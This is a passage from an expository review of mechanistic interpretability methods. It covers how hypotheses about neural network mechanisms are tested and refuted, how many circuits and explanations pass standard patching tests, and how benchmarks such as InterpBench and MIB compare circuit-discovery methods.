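This refuted the hypothesis that the models had learned the correct rules of inference. The simplest model, which had no information about word order, gave results consistent with the word-overlap shortcut. But BERT's results also contradicted strict use of the shortcut, which would score 0% on every type of pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs like "The pilot and the nurse saw the dentist" and "The pilot saw the nurse". BERT may have used the shortcut with exceptions, or some other rule.

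If BERT couldn't tell subjects from objects, that would also explain its 0% on swapped sentences. McCoy and colleagues considered this unlikely, because an earlier study had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects. They retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS, and most then did very well on HANS, so the original failures were not simply due to the models' architecture.

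Retraining may also have taught BERT new shortcuts. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence in the retraining data but left out those that did. BERT then got 0% of the omitted type right, perhaps because it had learned that passive sentences never imply the second sentence.

### A street map implied by taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between points in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and 97% of the new routes it produced were the shortest possible. This could suggest that the model had worked out the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

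A common test of this hypothesis is whether the model's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test can be, using a variant of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move as long as no column is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, it can predict a legal move for more than 99% of positions.

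If the model has a correct street map, two stronger predictions follow. When two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. When the intersections or destinations differ, the model should accept some continuation after one route that it rejects after the other. The smallest machine that produces a given behavior likewise groups input histories by the continuations they allow.

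| Routes used for training | Legal next turns | Pairs of equivalent routes with the same continuations | Distinguishing continuations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The continuations contradict the map hypothesis for all three models. Even the random-walk model, which distinguished different places almost perfectly, treated half of the pairs of equivalent routes as different. A linear probe, however, would have supported the hypothesis, because it could read the current intersection from the models' activations in 91% to 99% of cases.

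The result depends partly on a threshold. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each of its steps a probability above 1%. A model that gave a turn 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another would fail, although the difference is small, so they also tried other thresholds and acceptance rules. A transformer can pass the tests. When they tested models of the board game Othello, one trained on artificial games did well, while one trained on championship games did poorly.

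The models might also have learned the right map but made occasional errors. To check this, Vafa and colleagues randomly changed directions in routes from the true map, as often as the random-walk model made errors. They then reconstructed one map from these altered routes and another from the model's routes. The map from the altered routes was much closer to real Manhattan. The map from the model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others.

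The experiment thus refuted both a correct map and a correct map with random slips. The models might instead have used a distorted map, several local maps that don't fit together, or rules tied to familiar routes. To test detours, the experimenters gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model had ranked lowest. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%, which fits a mechanism that works mainly near familiar routes. The random-walk model's share stayed above 90%.

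### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. But one can predict a planet's path without calculating any forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. Accurate predictions of orbits therefore don't show that a model uses Newton's law.

Vafa (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, looked for a task on which a Newtonian model would behave differently from other models. The method, called an inductive bias probe, involves giving a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examining how it extrapolates. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate to the right forces. The model tested predicted trajectories very well but forces poorly. An automatic search for a formula that fitted its force predictions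 produced a nonsensical law of force.

This refuted the hypothesis that the model generalizes to new tasks using Newtonian mechanics. It did not rule out Kepler-like rules or many other ways of predicting orbits. The model may also calculate something like Newton's forces when it predicts an orbit, but fail to use them when it learns a new task. Ruling out that possibility requires assuming that a model reuses what it has learned.

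### What a failed prediction can be blamed on

Every test of a mechanism depends on additional assumptions of this kind. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. If a hypothesis and a set of auxiliary assumptions together imply a prediction that fails, then either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, and we can't tell which from the experiment alone. When a language model doesn't behave as predicted, a defender of the proposed mechanism can blame the wording of the prompt, random variation in the model's answers, or the way the experimenters scored them.

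The less certain A is, the less a failed prediction counts against H. Suppose that H has a probability of 50%, that A has a probability of 90% independently of H, and that the prediction succeeds exactly when both are true. The probability of failure is then 1 − 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.55. The probability that H is true but the prediction fails because A is false is 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. A failure therefore lowers the probability of H from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If A had a probability of only 50%, a failure would lower the probability of H only to about 33%.

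Investigators can therefore strengthen a refutation by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately, as Vafa and colleagues did with the random slips. McCoy and colleagues considered whether their sentences were too hard. They used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training set, and they tested people on some of the sentence pairs. Three linguists got 97% right, and ordinary participants got 76%. Unlike the models, the ordinary participants did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no.

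If some doubt remains, investigators can include it in the calculation. Tarantola and Valette (1981), in *Inverse problems = Quest for information*, proposed giving the errors of a theory a probability distribution, just like the errors of the data. If both follow bell curves, their variances add. Suppose the scale may be miscalibrated, and this error has a standard deviation of 0.2 kilograms, compared with 0.1 for the reading error. The total variance is then 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. For the pair (2.5, 2), which is half a kilogram off, the misfit falls from 25 to 0.25/0.05 = 5, and the likelihood rises from 1 in 270,000 to about 1 in 12. A large enough allowance for error can keep any hypothesis from being refuted, so investigators should justify it with separate evidence, such as weighing a known mass.

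### Claims too vague to fail

A test can't refute the claim that a model "really understands" arithmetic unless someone states which answers would contradict it. A high score would support the claim, and its defenders could blame a low score on the model's carelessness. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the mechanism as a program, or at least as a rule that excludes some observable results.

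An incomplete description of a mechanism can still be incompatible with many behaviors. The claim that a model ignores word order doesn't explain how the model judges sentences, but it implies that rearranging the words never changes the answer. A single rearrangement that clearly changes the answer, repeated often enough to rule out chance, would refute the claim.

Under Bayes' rule, a correct prediction also supports a precise hypothesis more than a vague one. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a single pattern of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and another assigns equal probability to all 1,024 possible patterns. If the predicted pattern occurs, the odds shift by a factor of 1,024 in favor of the precise hypothesis. Any other pattern would refute the precise hypothesis but not the vague one.

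### When the true mechanism is not on the list

Comparing candidates only with each other can hide that all of them are wrong. Suppose the scale reads 6 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the only candidates are (3, 1) and (2.5, 2). Their predictions are 20 and 15 standard deviations off. If they started with equal probabilities, the reading makes (2.5, 2) about 10³⁸ times as probable as (3, 1), although (2.5, 2) is almost certainly false.

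The statistician Gelman (2005) therefore prefers to look for flaws in a model without needing a rival model for comparison. One way is posterior predictive checking, in which a researcher simulates new data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data would be unusual among them. For the parcels, nearly all readings simulated from (2.5, 2) would lie between 4.2 and 4.8, so a reading of 6 would reveal a flaw in the model.

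When every candidate mechanism fails, the investigator has to revise the list or the assumptions behind it. *Geological realism in hydrogeological and geophysical inverse modeling* recommends alternating between the candidates and the data, and notes that the fault may lie in the noise model or in the program that computes the predictions. For networks, the list should also include mechanisms that produce good behavior only during tests.

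The pattern of errors can suggest what to add to a refuted mechanism. BERT scored 39% on one type of sentence, which contradicted both the strict shortcut's prediction of 0% and correct inference's prediction of 100%. A new candidate might be the shortcut with an exception for sentences joined by "and". The HANS results suggested this exception, so they can't also test it. The revised shortcut would have to predict BERT's answers to new sentences for which the original shortcut predicts different answers.

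## Do interventions on the internals single out one explanation?

An intervention can sometimes distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same outputs, because they may respond differently when an experimenter changes an activation mid-run. But the usual interventional tests seldom single out one explanation. In networks small enough for researchers to check every explanation of a given kind, thousands often passed the tests perfectly.

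### Swapping activations in a small network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network computes it for inputs a and b that are 0 or 1:

u₁ = ReLU(a + b), u₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = u₁ − 2u₂.

An output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Input (a, b) | u₁ | u₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
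| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

In activation patching, an experimenter copies an activation from one run into another, as He and colleagues did with attention heads. Which components seem important depends on the pair of inputs. Suppose we store u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1 from the input (1, 1) and copy them, one at a time, into a run on (1, 0), where the output is 1. Copying u₂ lowers the output to 1 − 2 = −1, which changes the answer to "no". Copying u₁ raises the output to 2 and the answer stays "yes", so only u₂ seems to matter. If we copy from a run on (0, 0) instead, only u₁ changes the answer.

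An interchange intervention is the same kind of swap, but researchers also perform it on a proposed algorithm and compare the results. For example, the algorithm might compute OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both are 1), then answer "yes" if OR is true and AND is false. The hypothesis is that u₁ carries OR and u₂ carries AND. With (0, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying OR from the source makes OR true in the algorithm and leaves AND false, so the algorithm answers "yes". Copying u₁ in the network gives u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, so the output is 2, which also means "yes". No ordinary input produces this combination of activations, so researchers could not have tested it by observing behavior alone.

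Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. With 16 ordered pairs of base and source and two variables, there are 32 single swaps. The outputs match on all of them, so the accuracy is 100%. If we assign AND to u₁ and OR to u₂ instead, the outputs match on only 12, or 37.5%.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions always have matching effects. Here the map could count OR as true when u₁ is above 0, and AND as true when u₂ is above 0. This works for all activations that the four inputs produce, but not for all possible values. If we set u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0, the algorithm answers "yes", but the network outputs 0.3, which means "no". In practice, researchers usually test only values that arise from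 actual inputs (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*).

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, rather than changing a variable and predicting a new answer. If u₁ matters only through OR, then in a run on (1, 0) we can replace it with its value on any input for which OR is true. Likewise, we can replace u₂ with its value on any input for which AND is false. The experimenter draws such replacements at random and checks whether the network performs as well as before. Here every answer stays the same. For example, u₁ = 2 from (1, 1) and u₂ = 0 from (0, 0) still give "yes". The hypothesis that u₂ is irrelevant would fail, because it also allows u₂ = 1 from (1, 1), which gives "no".

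Causal scrubbing doesn't reject hypotheses for drawing needless distinctions. For example, the hypothesis that u₁ matters through the exact number of ones allows fewer replacements than the OR hypothesis, and none of them changes the answer. The result also depends on what counts as the same output. The replacements above raised y from 1 to 2, so a test that required y to stay the same would reject the OR hypothesis.

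### Two circuits in one network

Now add two units to the network:

u₃ = ReLU(a − b), u₄ = ReLU(b − a), y = u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃ + u₄.

The new units compute XOR by a different algorithm: u₃ is 1 when only a is 1, and u₄ is 1 when only b is 1. The output is now 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To look for circuits, we can remove some units and check whether the others still give the right answers. Of the 16 possible selections of units, six give the right answer for all four inputs. Two of these six, {u₁, u₂} and {u₃, u₄}, share no units.

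Testing more inputs doesn't settle which pair is the better explanation. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the full network and the OR/AND pair output "yes", while u₃ and u₄ alone output "no". For (2, 0), u₃ and u₄ match the full network's output, but the OR/AND pair doesn't.

Interventions on single units favor the OR/AND pair, u₁ and u₂. We can make each of the 32 single swaps in the full network and again in a pair on its own. The two answers agree in 30 cases for u₁ and u₂, but in only 26 for u₃ and u₄.

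Swapping a whole pair produces a tie again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising restores a component's original activation in a run on an altered input, and tests whether the component is sufficient for the behavior. Noising puts an altered activation into the original run, and tests whether the component is necessary. In our network, copying either pair from a "yes" run into a "no" run changes the answer to "yes", so each pair is sufficient for "yes". Copying either pair from a "no" run into a "yes" run changes nothing, so neither is necessary. The network uses both pairs and each can replace the other, so the higher score of u₁ and u₂ on single swaps doesn't make them the mechanism.

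### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard tests guarantee a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, with random noise added to the inputs, and kept the networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They compared two ways of searching for an explanation.

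The circuit-first strategy looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behavior and then interprets it. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit alone, with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the unit's activation. A unit can often match more than one gate. In the network above, u₁ matches OR if activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, and AND if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

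The algorithm-first strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. There are 56 ways to write XOR in at most three steps with AND, OR and negation, excluding trivial repetitions. Méloux and colleagues tested only two of these algorithms on this network, by looking for groups of units that could carry their intermediate results. Both passed with an interchange accuracy of 100%, and they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways, so the test determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

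These totals include explanations that differ only slightly, since the same algorithm in another set of units counts as a new explanation. But they also leave out many, such as those in which a network could spread a gate over several units, because the search for interpretations assigned each gate to a single unit.

As the hidden layers grew from two units wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

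Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Noise during training lowered the number of circuits but raised the total number of interpretations, and it made no significant difference to the algorithm-first counts. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could list the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones.

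*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar experiments. Wider hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits, which fits the finding that training on several functions reduces the number of explanations.

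Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Their experiments don't show how many explanations would pass in a large language model, where nobody can list the candidates. They argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear at that scale should demonstrate it.

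### Circuits found with different prompts

Researchers usually search for a circuit in a language model by estimating how much each connection between components contributes to the output, averaged over a set of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts involve different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and kept the most important 5% of connections in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit disabled.

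| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits failed on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixture circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms.

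Rai and colleagues think the same can happen within one task. They varied the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit found using questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them before searching for circuits, and treating each group as a hypothesis about a separate mechanism.

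*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about another task. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence of words, for example by completing A B C D … A B C with D. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits and measured their overlap by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 0.37 on average. Circuits for different samples of equally common words overlapped by 0.39, almost the same amount, so the low overlap is not good evidence of different mechanisms.

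Connections that the search selected for just one frequency range also helped in the others, where their average benefit was 81% to 97% of that in their own range, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one circuit from an equivalence class, and that its choice is weak evidence about how the model treats rare words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue, and the tests did separate the circuits for the two rules.

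Both papers therefore test circuits on prompts other than those used to find them, instead of relying on overlap alone. If a circuit fails on the new prompts, that is evidence that it leaves out something the model needs for them. Success is weaker evidence for a single mechanism. In our small network, for example, the two pairs of units work on the same four inputs but use different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues have further evidence from interchange interventions, in which activations from one frequency range could replace those from another.

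The overlap between circuits also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily between tasks. In one of Google's Gemma 2 models, the circuits for logic problems and for the task with two names were identical. At the level of individual neurons, circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two closely related sets of questions.

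### Is a direction real if patching it works?

A network may spread a variable over several units, so researchers also patch along directions. If v is a direction of length 1, h the base activations and h′ the source activations, the patched activations are

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

The patch changes only the part of the activation vector h that lies along the direction v. In distributed alignment search, researchers train v so that the patched network gives the answers that an algorithm predicts.

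*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this search can find directions that the network doesn't normally use. Its example has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, so it computes y = x. The signal passes through h₃, because h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is always 0. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, copying h₃ gives the activations (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Patching instead along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂. Both directions would get a perfect interchange score, but Makelov and colleagues consider the one through h₁ and h₂ an illusion.

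Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. A score of 0% means a patch leaves the model's preference for the right name unchanged, and 100% means it removes the preference on average. In one layer of ordinary hidden units, a trained direction scored 46.7%, although patching the entire layer scored −8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the score fell to 13.5%. The same step lowered the score from 140.7% to 127.5% for a direction they regard as genuine, which lies in the stream of activations that all layers read from and add to.

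Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test would reject h₃ in the three-unit example. They calculate that removing the part of h₃ that can't affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output would be 1.8 instead of 5.

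This calculation leaves the trimmed direction at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But trimming and rescaling the disputed direction produces the same direction, so it also gives 5, and the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions, so the distinction is artificial here. They consider it meaningful in their GPT-2 case, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

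Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Intervening on the trained direction in the hidden layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one of them can contribute a good deal without changing the answer on its own.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how patching part of a layer can have a larger effect than patching the whole layer. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything. Suppose two activations both increase by 1, and their output weights are 3 and −1. Patching both raises the output by 2, but patching only the first raises it by 3. Patching only the first has a larger effect because the second lowers the output by 1,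 not because the first isolates the variable better.

Training can favor such parts. In an Alibaba model that judged film reviews, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. The training objective rewarded larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed it to target the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers can therefore check a learned direction by comparing it with a patch of the whole layer, which involves no training. The comparison shows how much of the effect comes from the method, but either direction in the three-unit network could still produce an effect of the right size.

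### With a complex enough map, almost any algorithm fits

Directions are a limited way to look for variables, because they are always weighted sums of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map between activations and the variables of an algorithm. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, with a perfect interchange score on swaps between actual inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

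- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activations identify the input, so a complex map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them and store each one separately. After a swap, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

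The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the task with two names, complex maps reached 100% accuracy even for Pythia models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the experiment went beyond what the theorem guarantees. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, however, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that even their most complex map was too small for that algorithm.

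How complex a map must be to work may still be evidence about the network. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task with two names, simpler maps began to work, and a linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training. But there is no general rule for how complex a map can be before its success stops counting as evidence. If we allow all maps, the test excludes almost nothing, a difficulty Hewitt and Liang had already faced with powerful probes. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but we may then miss variables that the network encodes in other ways. The choice of which maps to allow is therefore a prior assumption about how networks store variables.

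### What to ask of an explanation

One response is to require several tests at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states, and that researchers should leave out a component only if they show that it has no causal role. In our four-unit network, neither pair would then count as a complete explanation, because the pair it leaves out also changes the answer when we copy it into a "no" run. More tests reduce the number of candidates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers can always narrow them to one. They draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

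Researchers can also accept an equivalence class of explanations and say what its members have in common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that every claim should specify the quantity being estimated, the permitted interventions and the explanations that these interventions can't tell apart. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, this supports a claim about the effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new ways of evading the model's safeguards. New interventions can distinguish between explanations that earlier ones couldn't.

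Sun and Toneva compare the equivalence classes of two models. They alter components of each model that play no part in the behavior, to produce variants that should share the original's algorithm. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in half of the comparisons, as expected if the two models are in the same class, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

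To test this, Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, the scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. In language models, however, the method requires a circuit, which determines the components researchers may alter. If several circuits pass the usual tests, the score may depend on which one they choose.

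Other researchers care only whether an explanation helps them predict or control a model. Méloux and colleagues note that these researchers don't need a unique explanation, and that the dispute about directions is partly about this goal, since a direction can be useful for control even if the network doesn't normally use it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests doesn't show when the explanation will work elsewhere. For example, an engineer who explains the four-unit network by u₁ and u₂ would predict all four answers correctly. But if the engineer then sets both units to zero to prevent any "yes", u₃ and u₄ will still produce one for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

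## How is a claimed mechanism validated, and how many experiments does that take?

Researchers validate a claimed mechanism by testing predictions that go beyond the data that suggested it. For networks, Sharkey and colleagues recommend predicting the effect of disabling a component, explaining unusual errors, and replacing part of the network with a handmade part that follows the proposed mechanism. They complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Geophysicists can't dig to the Earth's core to check a model, so they validate models in other ways, most of which have a counterpart for networks.

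| Check | In geophysics | In interpretability | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Compare the model's predictions with the measurements | Measure a circuit's faithfulness | Other mechanisms that fit equally well |
| Recovery of a known answer | Simulate measurements of an invented Earth and try to recover it | Search for the circuit in a network built to contain a known one | Failures on structures unlike the invented ones |
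| Error bars | Calculate how measurement errors affect the estimate | Repeat the circuit search on resampled prompts | Errors that recur in every repetition |
| Resolution analysis | Calculate which averages the measurements determine | No standard counterpart | Errors in the assumed forward map |

The rod with a known mass and moment shows how a recovery test can mislead. Suppose its density rises linearly from 0.5 at the left end to 1.5 at the right. If we simulate the two measurements and choose the smallest density profile that fits them, we recover this line exactly. If the density is instead 6r² − 6r + 2, which is 2 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle, the rod has the same mass and moment as one with a constant density of 1, so the method returns that constant density. Someone who had tested only straight lines would think that the method always works. Resolution analysis would reveal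 the problem without any simulated rods.

### Three tests for a circuit

A faithfulness score does not show how faithful a circuit needs to be, or whether all of its parts are necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposed three statistical tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The test tolerates a circuit that wins on 40% to 60% of prompts.
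- **Independence.** After experimenters disable the circuit, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the experimenters added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The tests were applied to six circuits. Two came from networks built to run a known program, and earlier studies had found the other four in trained transformers.

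| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two constructed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting the next variable name in a description of code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The task with two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, and the other circuits from trained models came from smaller transformers. The experimenters could remove about half the connections from the dates circuit, and about a fifth from the names circuit, without making either less faithful. Even so, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

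Passing the equivalence or independence test is only weak evidence for a circuit, because a flawed circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. For example, a circuit that outperforms the model on 70% of prompts should fail the equivalence test. With ten prompts, it would typically outperform the model on seven. But a circuit with an acceptable rate of 60% would do at least that well in 38% of such experiments, so seven out of ten isn't enough to reject the flawed circuit. The paper didn't measure how often its tests miss a flawed circuit.

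The results also depended on how the experimenters disabled components. When they replaced activations with those from altered prompts, disabling all of GPT-2 Small did less damage than disabling only the circuit for names or dates. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

Nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2, so researchers build networks with known mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts a readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers can then test whether an interpretability method recovers the program. According to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

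Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct such programs from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the right function. In roughly 40% of cases, it produced a different program with the same behavior. A claim about the network's function based on one of these programs would be correct, but a claim about its algorithm might be wrong.

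Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that features don't share units, so a method might succeed on these networks and fail on ordinary ones. To get more realistic test cases, they trained networks to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component and, during training, penalized the network whenever swapping that component's activations didn't have the effect implied by the program.

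This penalty alone does not guarantee that the network uses only the planned circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component should compute 3x. Two unassigned components might add x and −x. These cancel, so the output is right and swapping the planned component has the predicted effect, but swapping just one of the unassigned components changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that applies when swapping an unassigned component changes the output. They trained the networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. The unassigned components may still affect the output for inputs outside the task.

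InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight cases. Gupta and colleagues compared methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which tests connections one by one, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. The difference between the two had been much less clear in an earlier comparison. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, did poorly in its basic form. A version that averages gradients over several steps between the original and the altered prompt was competitive with ACDC.

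The networks in InterpBench are small, and each performs a single task with a single planned circuit. A trained language model may use several mechanisms for the same task, and success on InterpBench doesn't show that a method can handle more than one.

### Comparing methods on ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which appeared in 2025, compares methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. One track concerns circuits, and the other concerns the variables that activations encode. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the definition of faithfulness that MIB uses for a circuit C in a model N:

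f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to an alternative, and ∅ is the model with everything disabled. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the disabled model and 3 for the circuit, then f = 0.75. A circuit that omits components working against the right answer may reach m = 6, which gives f = 1.5.

MIB computes f for nine circuits that contain between 0.1% and 50% of the model, and summarizes the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so f = 1.5 improves the score. It suits researchers who want a circuit that does the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so f = 1.5 counts as an error of 0.5. This score suits researchers who want to explain what the model does. The benchmark also tests methods on InterpBench networks,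 where the true circuit is known.

| Method | Planted circuits (higher is better) | CMD, two names in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, replacing activations with their average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The second method found the planted circuits better than the third, but its circuits in GPT-2 Small were much less faithful than the third's. A method's rank on faithfulness may therefore not match its rank on recovering a known circuit, though the two results don't directly contradict each other because they come from different networks.

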